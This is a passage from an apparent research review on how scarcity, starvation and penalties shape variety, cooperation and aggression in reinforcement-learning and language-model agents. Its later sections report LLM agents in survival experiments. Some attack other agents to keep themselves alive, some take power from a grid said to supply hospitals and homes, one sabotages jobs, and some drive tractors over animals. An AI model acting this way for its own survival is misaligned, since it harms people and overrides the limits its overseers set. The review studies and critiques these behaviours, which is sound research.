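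The benefit here comes from competition for space, since nothing kills a clam and the worst outcome is a reward of zero. Varying the population size helped but was not essential. Agents trained in a constant crowd of 32 also found the patches, though less consistently, and they later went back to settling early. Crowding broadened the search but did not make each agent's behaviour lastingly more varied, because a trained clam on its own follows one best policy.

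The second game, Allelopathy, rewards specialising. Two kinds of shrub grow in a field and suppress each other's growth. A grazer's reward rises with each successive shrub of the same kind, up to 250, but drops back to 1 when it switches. If the reward rises by 1 each time, a grazer earns 55 from ten shrubs of one kind and 10 from ten shrubs of alternating kinds. Specialists in different shrubs also help each other, because each removes the shrubs that suppress the other's food.

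Leibo and colleagues compared four species of 240 agents each with one species of 960, both on 60 islands. The four species earned more, in total and per agent, both when the two shrubs were equally common and when the more common shrub gave a grazer a reward of at most 8. Island populations reached the same size with one species as with four, so the final level of crowding does not explain the difference. As in Neural MMO, separate networks made it easier for agents to develop different habits. The game also directly rewarded specialisation, and its rules included no starvation or danger.

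### A survival test without a ranking

Malthusian reinforcement learning still favours whatever earns the most reward. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) removes this preference. It is inspired by nature, where an organism has to survive long enough to reproduce but does not have to be the best at anything.

Brant and Stanley's method evolves mazes and maze-solving agents side by side. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which describes a related algorithm, an agent in their method may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one agent solves it. An agent that takes a long detour is as eligible to reproduce as one that finds the shortest route. Brant and Stanley did not measure or reward novelty and kept no archive of past behaviour, yet a single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes.

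This is good evidence that selection by survival alone can produce variety, but weaker evidence that harshness does, because an agent only has to solve one maze. Difficulty is also limited, since a maze that no agent can solve leaves no offspring. Each new solvable maze gives agents another way to pass, so the number of ways to survive can grow as evolution proceeds. Limiting resources can also help. A later version of the method does this and keeps its population diverse without comparing individuals' genes.

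POET evolves environments and agents together, and Fanti notes that it often produces environments that agents cannot solve by training only in them. An agent may need to learn something in another environment first. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of POET that evolves video-game levels. This version rarely transferred policies between evolutionary branches, but the transfers were crucial to its success. Danger and shortage do not provide these transfers, and a world so harsh that only one branch survives would prevent them.

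### Making the test stricter

To test whether harshness itself increases variety, an experimenter has to vary only the difficulty of survival. This is hard in most simulated ecologies because many interacting rules determine how difficult it is to survive. In Polyworld, for example, creatures must live long enough to mate but can kill one another for food, so survival may become harder as better fighters evolve.

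Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) avoided this problem in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* by using a world called Chromaria, where a single number sets the difficulty. Its creatures have coloured bodies and must plant themselves on ground with a similar mix of colours. Those that fail disappear without offspring. Every creature that succeeds gets an offspring, so the creatures do not compete. A successful creature's body also becomes part of the ground, where it may provide a suitable place for later creatures.

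The researchers ran 50 simulations from the same ancestor, each for 350,000 reproductions, and changed only how closely the colours had to match. In ten of the runs, every creature reproduced no matter what it did. To measure variety, they sorted bodies into 216 colour categories and counted how many were occupied at some point in a run. They also counted the separate clusters of occupied categories at any one time.

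| Required match | Runs | Categories filled, of 216 | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| No test | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

The forgiving worlds had the widest range of behaviour, and variety fell as the test became stricter. In the strict worlds, creatures kept close to their ancestor's colours and followed simple rules, such as turning left at a border between magenta and blue and then planting on white.

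Without a survival test, the creatures filled every colour category, but their behaviour became aimless and many crashed into walls. They eventually stopped trying to plant, and evolution stagnated in all of these runs. With any of the three tests, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled. A survival test therefore seems necessary to preserve useful behaviour, but the most forgiving one was enough and allowed the most variety.

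The size of the effect may be specific to Chromaria. Both the test and the measure of variety concern colour, so a strict test directly restricts what the researchers counted. They judged behaviour by watching the creatures and did not score it. They also suggest that longer runs might compensate for a strict test, in which case harsh worlds may still produce variety, but more slowly.

Few other experiments vary harshness alone. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* found slightly more varied actions when upkeep was higher, but its language-model agents did not learn from dying, so the result cannot show which strategies survival pressure would preserve over many generations. Most of the evidence that a harder survival test reduces variety comes from Chromaria, and no comparable experiment supports the opposite view.

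### Learning only from what survives

A harsh world can also narrow the behaviour of a single learning system. Dodgson and colleagues retrained a language model on the attempts that gained it storage space. They describe this as selection by the environment without a reward function, although it works much like a design that uses rewards but no penalties.

They trained three copies of a model with about 7 billion parameters, producing 13 versions of each. The copies followed the same procedure up to version 5. After that, one learned from all its successful attempts so far, one from its three latest batches and one from its three most successful batches. The table gives the average share of the available storage that each gained in separate tests.

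| Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Three latest batches | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Three most successful batches | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Dodgson and colleagues represented each strategy as a point in a space where similar strategies lie close together, and measured variety as the points' average squared distance from their centre. They report that this distance shrank while performance improved. Early versions tried scattered approaches, and later versions repeated a few reliable ones. New strategies appeared, but the models merged or abandoned old ones much more often. In the forager example, living off the poor patch also disappears because it no longer yields enough.

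The copy trained on its most successful batches reached 11.6 per cent at version 10 and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mixture of strategies that each worked in their own setting but did not fit together. If they are right, variety can harm a learner when it comes from circumstances that no longer apply. However, their strategy maps show pruning in this copy too, so the explanation is uncertain.

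The evidence for the overall narrowing is limited. Dodgson and colleagues plot the decline but give no figures for it, and they trained only one copy under each scheme. At version 5, before the schemes diverged, one copy already gained twice as much storage as another, so chance alone can produce large differences. None of the copies was trained on unselected attempts, so it is unclear whether the survival test caused the narrowing or whether retraining a model on its own output would have caused it anyway.

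The models did develop one unexpected habit. In the later data-gathering runs, two of the copies never succeeded with their first piece of code, although more of their code ran overall than at the start. Dodgson and colleagues interpret these initial failures as deliberate, because error messages provide useful information. A simpler explanation is that the training data included every step of a successful attempt, so an attempt with several errors and corrections supplied more examples than one that worked immediately. This could teach a model to fail first even if the errors didn't help it.

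## Do scarcity and punishment make learning agents cooperate or fight?

A harsh environment can also change how agents treat one another. When food runs short, an agent can leave some to grow back, take it before others do, or drive its rivals away. Learning agents have done all three in different simulations, and the rules of each simulation largely explain which behaviour appeared.

### Apples and a beam

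In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small grid. An apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied how quickly apples regrew and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained each agent separately with deep Q-learning for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. Aggression rose as apples became scarcer and as hits removed rivals for longer.

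Scarcity makes attacking more worthwhile because the attacker gains more from removing its rival and loses fewer apples while aiming. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent can eat at most one apple every two steps, takes four steps to aim and fire, and puts its rival out for 25 steps. If apples are so plentiful that both agents eat at full speed, the attacker gains nothing and loses 2 apples. If the patch produces only one apple every five steps and the agents share them equally, each gets 0.1 apples per step. The attacker then gains 2.5 extra apples from being alone for 25 steps and loses 0.4 while aiming.

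An agent gives up very few apples by firing when apples are scarce, so some of the firing may have come from agents that had nothing else to do while they waited. But idleness would not explain why agents fired more when a hit kept the rival out for longer. In the example, doubling the rival's absence doubles the agent's gain without changing what it gives up to fire.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents, trained with plentiful apples, against aggressive ones, trained with scarce apples. Where individual and common interests conflicted, the result was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent collects more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both collect more if neither attacks than if both do. Two aggressive agents take turns putting each other out of the game, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

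More capable agents were more aggressive in this game. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily, probably because an attacker gets extra apples only after the rival has gone. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. But when apples regrew faster than one agent could collect them, even the far-sighted agents did not learn to attack.

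In a second game, Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. Joint captures became more common when Leibo and colleagues raised the bonus for them or widened the area that counted as nearby. The wolves also found two ways to cooperate: they could meet first and hunt together, or one could find the prey and wait for the other. Wolfpack has no penalties and no hunger, so rewards alone produced cooperation and even a little variety. But the designers rewarded cooperation directly, which requires knowing in advance what cooperation looks like.

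### A stock that can run out

Agents in Gathering cannot ruin their food supply, because each apple grows back on schedule no matter how many they eat. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples were left nearby.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
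|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | until the next episode |

An agent that picks the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. As in Gathering, agents have a beam that doesn't directly affect anybody's reward. One hit removes the target for 25 steps.

A single agent learned to harvest apples without exhausting the supply, but groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too clumsy to deplete the apples much, and they soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became efficient harvesters and used up the apples by about the middle of each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

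The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents began to fight. They first learned to remove rivals when apples were very scarce, and later did so when apples were more plentiful too. With some agents always out of the game, fewer harvested at once and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove rivals, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

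Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure, as with the trades and deaths among the 16 language-model agents. The supply lasted longer, but peace, measured by the time agents spent in the game, declined steadily. The final harvest was only slightly larger than at the start of training, so fighting did little more than repair the damage that skilful harvesting had caused.

The agents also used the beam more than was best for the group. After 3,000 episodes, each agent did better by using it, whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for all of them to do so. The average return would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

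In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, inequality depended on the walls. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. On one of these maps, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up. Extra entrances or missing walls removed this advantage.

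### Predators that can starve

Agents cannot starve in either apple game, and one that eats nothing scores zero. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021) added starvation. Their shark-like predators chase small fish in a continuous two-dimensional world. A fish can reproduce only if it sees no predator, enough time has passed since it last reproduced and the population is below a limit. A predator starts with a set number of steps to live, and each catch extends its life by a fixed amount.

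A catch gives a reward of 10, and there are no other rewards or penalties. Predators in the shared catch zone, the area within a set distance of the catch, split the 10 equally. The researchers trained the predators with PPO, and each result is an average over 20 trained models, each tested 20 times.

Two predators went through much the same phases as the apple harvesters. At first they could not hunt, then they caught every fish, and finally they learned to keep a small stock alive. In one demonstration with at most six fish, they left about two alive. Early in training they swam at full speed all the time, but later they alternated between fast hunting and waiting. Ritz and colleagues call this herding, and count an episode as successful if between one and ten fish are alive at the end.

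The amount of herding depended on how many fish there were at the start and how long a predator could live without eating. The experiments used 2, 5 and 10 fish and initial survival times from 200 to 2,000 steps. Herding was most common with few fish and a long survival time, but there was none with few fish and a short survival time.

Predators therefore showed the most restraint when food was scarce but they had plenty of time before starving. Ritz and colleagues suggest that predators learn restraint when the stock is small because they soon experience what happens when it runs out. With many fish, they can hunt greedily for a long time and collect a lot of reward before facing that problem. A short survival time discourages restraint because a predator about to starve gains nothing from fish born after its death.

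The researchers also tested whether predators would hunt together. They made the predators slower than the fish and removed the walls, so a lone predator could no longer trap a fish in a corner. A catch counted as cooperative if both predators were in the shared catch zone. These are the results for runs that started with ten fish and used the smallest catch zone. The fish's top speed is 0.08.

| Predator speed | Failed episodes, 1,500 steps to live | Failed episodes, 500 steps to live | Cooperative catches, 1,500 steps | Cooperative catches, 500 steps |
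|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 2% | 11% | 44% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 27% |

Cutting the survival time made the slowest predators fail in nearly every episode but hardly changed the share of catches that were cooperative. Few of these predators caught even one fish, so the cooperative share of 100 per cent is not very informative. Ritz and colleagues conclude that starvation pressure can prevent learning. The fastest predators never failed at either survival time.

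Making the fish harder to catch did more for cooperation than making the predators hungrier. In a separate set of tests, doubling the distance at which fish could see a predator led to almost full cooperation in 9 of 12 settings. A lone hunter keeps the whole reward of 10, so hunting together is worthwhile only if it makes catches much more likely. The measure of cooperation is loose, since it counts a predator that just happens to be nearby. It was harder to meet with three predators, and all three were present at no more than 59 per cent of catches. Slowing the predators further or improving the fish's sight led to too many failures.

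Ritz and colleagues were surprised that starvation did not lead to greedy competition. However, these predators could not attack each other, because the rule that lets one predator stun another by colliding with it was off by default. In separate tests with stunning on, the researchers expected more attacks when fish were scarce, as in Gathering, but found no significant relationship between scarcity and attacks. The predators learned to avoid collisions because a stunned partner meant fewer catches.

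### Restraint, rivals and time

The three worlds differ in what an agent gains by leaving food alone, whether it can get rid of rivals, and whether it could die before it benefits from its restraint.

| World | Benefit of leaving food | Removing rivals | Starvation | What groups learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | None, because apples return at a fixed rate | Possible | No | To attack when apples are scarce |
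| Commons | More apples later, shared with many others | Possible | No | To strip the map, then to attack |
| Predators and fish | More fish later, shared with one or two others | Impossible in the starvation tests | Yes | To spare fish, if they had enough time |

A small calculation connects these differences. Suppose a predator can catch the last fish now for a reward of 10, or spare it and make three later catches possible, for a total reward of 30. Ignoring discounting, a lone predator should wait. Two predators that share the later catches equally get 15 each, so waiting is still better. Twelve predators get only 2.5 each, a quarter of the reward for catching the fish now.

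A predator also gains nothing by waiting if a rival will take the fish anyway. It has to catch the fish first or keep the rival away. The agent with the only beam kept rivals away by guarding a territory, which gave it the full benefit of its own restraint. Waiting doesn't help either if the predator starves before the new fish appear.

Each of the three factors has some experimental support within a single study. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent harvested sustainably, while groups without a beam did not. Disabling the beam showed what the ability to remove rivals contributed. Ritz and colleagues directly varied the time available. Comparisons between the worlds are less reliable because the worlds also differ in learning algorithm, number of agents and how agents move.

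A designer who wants restraint could therefore reward it instead of making the environment harsher. One way is to give every agent the whole group's reward. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for such dilemmas, includes this method among its baselines. In the example, each of the twelve predators would then compare a reward of 30 with one of 10 and spare the fish. This works only if one designer controls all the agents' rewards.

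### A taboo on poisonous berries

Agents could use either beam on anyone, so neither was designed as a punishment for bad behaviour. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) gave agents a reason to punish particular acts. Eight agents gather berries of many colours, with enough berries that nobody has to compete for them. Each berry gives 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, its reward for each further berry drops to 1 point.

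The delay makes it hard to learn which berries are poisonous, because the agent has usually eaten many others by the time the poison takes effect. A taboo shortens the time between the act and a bad consequence. An agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked with a colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Any other agent can then hit it with a beam, which removes the mark.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group |
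|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Any other agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first forbade no berries, the second forbade only the poisonous berry, and the third also forbade one harmless berry, a taboo they call a "silly rule". They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets with taboos. Each population had 12 agents, 8 of which took part in any one episode.

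The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. After the initial learning period, the group with a taboo earned more than the group without rules, even after counting the losses from punishment. The penalty taught agents something that the poison's harmful effects alone did not. Because the poison was harmful in all three versions, the penalty's advantage came from its timing.

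Adding the harmless taboo improved results further for a time. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. Agents with two taboos also spent less time poisoned, and later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

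This seems odd, because punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry only hurts the group. The group loses 20 points, about as much as an agent loses to poison over seven berries. The order in which agents learn explains the result. They first stop punishing agents that have done nothing wrong, then get better at punishing those that have broken a taboo, and only then learn to avoid forbidden berries. A forbidden berry is worth 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating the berry stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent. A group that enforces the taboo poorly may not reach that level.

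A second taboo, on a harmless berry, gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender requires the same skills whichever berry it ate, so punishing those who eat the harmless berry also makes agents better at enforcing the taboo on the poisonous one. But agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately.

Differences between populations fit this account. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance because there were only 15 populations. The researchers also took agents out of training and put each in an empty room with a single object. Those trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

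*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The extra taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify and when there were more agents, but neither pattern was regular, and the benefit was greatest with eight agents. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to hitting innocent agents, but none with both taboos did.

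These results are better evidence that penalties can improve behaviour than that they make it more varied. The rule against a harmless food improves enforcement but slightly narrows an obedient agent's diet. The group's higher returns were also temporary, and the researchers suggest that one reason may be the continuing burden of enforcing a useless rule.

### Who has a reason to punish?

Köster and colleagues built the taboos into the environment, which marked agents that ate forbidden berries and gave other agents 35 points for each correct hit. In the version without taboos, attackers lost 20 points for every hit, and agents were quickest to learn to stop firing. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule when enforcement gains them points, but it doesn't explain why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off.

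*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) identifies this as a wider weakness in research on learning agents. Some earlier designs simply add punishment as an available action, while others rely on reputations or assume that punishing brings a reward. The paper aims to have agents learn a reasonable and effective punishment policy. It also describes methods that make punishment depend on conditions such as how an agent's own payoff compares with its neighbours' average. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, applies different punishment strategies to groups of language-model agents.

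The berry game partly supports the argument that punishment promotes cooperation without requiring additional rewards, because the punisher gains the same 35 points that the offender loses. But the punisher also loses 20 points that no one else receives, so punishment saves resources only if the threat of it prevents most offences. Köster and colleagues' groups came closer to this late in training, when punishments became rarer because agents ate fewer forbidden berries.

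Punishment might also make a group more varied by pushing its members into different roles. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* proposes that self-interested learners will not take on poorly rewarded work, even if the group needs it, but that sanctions between agents are enough to make some of them do it. The effect on variety would depend on what the agents punish. They have a reason to specialise if neglecting necessary work is penalised, but would become more alike if the group punished any departure from the majority.

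## How do language-model agents behave when their survival is at stake?

In Gathering, agents learned to attack when resources were scarce. Language models in survival experiments usually only read about danger in a prompt, so these studies show how an existing model responds to pressure, not what a model would learn from it. In most of them, behaviour depended more on the model and the wording of the prompt than on the amount of pressure.

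### Two agents without food

In the grid world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, the prompt says that agents die when their energy runs out and that they can "attack and kill" others for energy, though it doesn't set survival as a goal. It also lists each agent's parent and descendants and asks for its "thoughts and feelings", which could easily lead a model to portray the agent as a living creature.

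The first experiments gave agents plenty of energy. GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Most reproduced as soon as they had the 150 units it requires, but a substantial minority saved up much more first. This variety arose without hardship, even though all the agents started from the same prompt. In a world with two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Whether abundance makes agents idle seems to depend on the model.

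The researchers then ran two harsher tests. In the first, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other and took its energy. In the second, the researchers prompted an agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, either by a safe path or through a poison zone that would soon kill it. The published averages and standard deviations match six trials per model in each condition, so the table gives counts out of six. The "game" columns show trials in which the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

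| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
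| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Three of the eight models attacked. The researchers conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count as larger, never attacked. The first test provides little evidence about scarcity because no pair of agents played with food available. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked occasionally in a bigger world with food, but that world also had up to 60 agents and ran for 1,000 steps, so the two settings are hard to compare.

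The added sentence cut GPT-4o's attacks from five in six trials to one in six. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the drop shows a genuine survival instinct in the original version. It fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever story the prompt sets up, since one sentence was enough to change the story. In preliminary experiments, however, agents behaved much the same when the prompt said "attack" or "attack and eliminate" instead of "attack and kill".

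In the treasure test, four models gave up the task in four of six trials when the path led through poison. GPT-4o-mini's result is weak evidence of avoidance, because it followed the instruction only half the time even when the path was safe. Turning back isn't clearly disobedience, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. Designers who add hazards to a world usually want agents to avoid them, and these agents did so after only reading about the danger.

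### A power supply taken from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varies scarcity directly and gives agents a harmful way to escape it. Four copies of the same model try to keep their power above zero for 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units each. They can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery or take 10 from a city grid. The prompt says that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and is a major ethical violation. Unlike the prompt in the previous study, it also makes survival the agent's primary goal.

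At the high level, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds 30. At the medium level, both figures are 15. At the low level, they are 10, so each agent is 2.5 units short and the battery holds exactly enough to cover all four shortfalls. Only the low level threatens anyone's survival. The table shows how many times the four agents together used the forbidden grid, averaged over ten runs at each level.

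| Model | High power | Medium power | Low power | Survivors at low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
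| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

Scarcity increased grid use among the four heaviest users, but it was not the main cause of their misconduct. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used the grid about 25 times per run even when each already had more than twice the power it needed. At the low level, they took 360 units from the grid to cover a total shortage of 10. Six of the eleven models did not change their grid use significantly between levels.

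Much of the increase also came before survival was in danger. Between the high and medium levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash's total rose by 9.6 uses, although every agent could have finished both versions by doing nothing. At the low level, where survival was in danger, it rose by only another 1.7. For Qwen 2.5 72B the two increases were 7.9 and 3.7, and DeepSeek-R1 used the grid slightly less at the low level than at the medium one. These models may have reacted to having little power without working out whether it was enough. The simulation makes this mistake more likely, because it warns an agent of a "personal crisis" whenever its power falls below 5, even if only two turns remain.

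The two models that almost never drew power from the grid lost more than half their agents at the low level. They could have avoided these losses without harming people. Mohammadi and Yavari's figures imply that the Claude agents took almost exactly the 10 units in the battery, enough to keep all four alive if they had divided it evenly. An agent that draws the maximum of 5 units takes two agents' shares. Hardly any agent of any model transferred power to another, so even those that avoided harming people rarely cooperated with each other.

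Scarcity also made some agents' behaviour less varied. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents sent 3.1 messages or invitations per run at the high level but only 0.2 at the low level, where they did little except collect power. Their runs also became more alike, as the standard deviation of grid use fell from 7.5 to 2.2. However, seven of the eleven models communicated more at the low level than at the high one.

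### Guilt as a written penalty

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried a penalty on the two Gemini and Qwen models that used the grid most. After an agent used the grid, they added a message to its next prompt saying that it felt a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to rectify its mistake. The agent lost no power. After agents shared power or spent time together at the discussion table, another message said that they felt satisfaction. The results table gives grid uses per run at the low level.

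| Messages | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Both | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Both, with a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Both feelings described in advance | 8.5 | 20.8 |

The guilt message cut harm by more than 70 per cent, and nearly all the agents still survived. They also began to apologise and to give power away. This is some of the better evidence that a penalty can improve a prompted agent's behaviour, even when it takes nothing from the agent.

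It is less clear that guilt works better than satisfaction. An agent sees the guilt message as soon as it uses the grid, but it sees the satisfaction message only after behaving sociably, which these agents rarely did. Sun and colleagues' exploration bonus had a similar weakness. The guilt message also does more than report a feeling, because an "impulse to rectify" is close to an instruction to make amends.

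For Gemini, describing both feelings in the original prompt worked about as well as sending messages after the act, but for Qwen it worked much less well. Some agents told in advance planned to use the grid first and make up for it afterwards, accepting guilt in exchange for using it. At the high power level, Gemini agents given the advance description used the grid 2.7 times per run, compared with 4.8 for those that received messages after the act. The best way to deliver such a penalty therefore depends on the model and the situation.

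### Fewer jobs and a shared goal

Agents in *The Energy Society* can run out of energy just by thinking too much, and no resource is forbidden. Every token uses energy, and larger models use more per token. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent without energy shuts down until another donates some. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive version of the experiment and the group's energy in the cooperative version.

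The researchers ran each version five times with 12 jobs per round and five times with 6. The figures are the energy each model earned per unit it spent, so a model with a figure below 1 is running down its reserves.

| Model | Competitive, 12 jobs | Competitive, 6 jobs | Cooperative, 12 jobs | Cooperative, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
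| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.42 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Two small models did better with fewer jobs in the cooperative version. Both chose more of the hardest questions and answered a larger share of them correctly. They also spent less energy deciding what to do. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, used 42 units per decision, down from 74. Choosing from a shorter list takes less thought, so halving the number of jobs removed some pressure as well as adding some. Results varied a good deal between runs, and five runs are too few to tell whether the smaller differences are real.

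The goal in the prompt mattered more than the number of jobs. Agents in the competitive version never donated, whether jobs were plentiful or scarce. In the cooperative version, donations made up 29 per cent of Gemma's actions with 12 jobs and 24 per cent with 6. In the runs with 12 jobs, almost all the donations went to the two larger models, which used energy least efficiently, and Gemma sometimes shut down as a result.

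When the researchers removed the extra charge for large models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated in either version. The risk of shutdown therefore prompted donations among cooperative agents but not among competitive ones. This help may not have been desirable, since no model in the 12-job cooperative version earned as much as it spent.

The researchers also let agents pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in total, all in the competitive version. Sabotage uses up an agent's turn, so the agent loses a chance to earn as well as the 10 units. These runs offered 12 jobs, and agents might sabotage more often if there were fewer.

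### Two units of fuel to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder kind of pressure, in which behaving well uses up fuel. Language models direct tractors that bring in corn across a pasture. When an animal blocks the way, the model loses nothing by driving over it, while swerving around it usually uses 2 units of fuel. In the paper's example, a tractor starts with about 200 units, and no tractor ran out in practice. The test therefore measures how much fuel a model will use to avoid causing harm when its survival is not in danger.

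Nine models each played 30 shifts with a briefing that told them to behave as a moral agent should. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4 per cent of the animals by driving over them, and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8 per cent. Terra also harvested the most corn, so sparing animals did not reduce its harvest much. Brazilek and colleagues report that the penalty for swerving affected how often four of six models killed animals. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they spared farm animals partly to protect the farmer's property.

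The same game contains an effective penalty. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor, and every model avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks, even GPT-4o mini, which drove over nearly every animal. Unlike a learning agent, a prompted one can avoid the rocks from the start because it can read the penalty. The designers set no penalty for hitting animals, and the models did not avoid them as carefully.

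Changing the briefing had a much larger effect than a few units of fuel could. Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals when given the moral instruction, but all six killed more than 84 per cent without it. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39 per cent. An irrelevant passage of the same length made no difference, so the content of the lines caused the increase.

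### Shutdown as the threat

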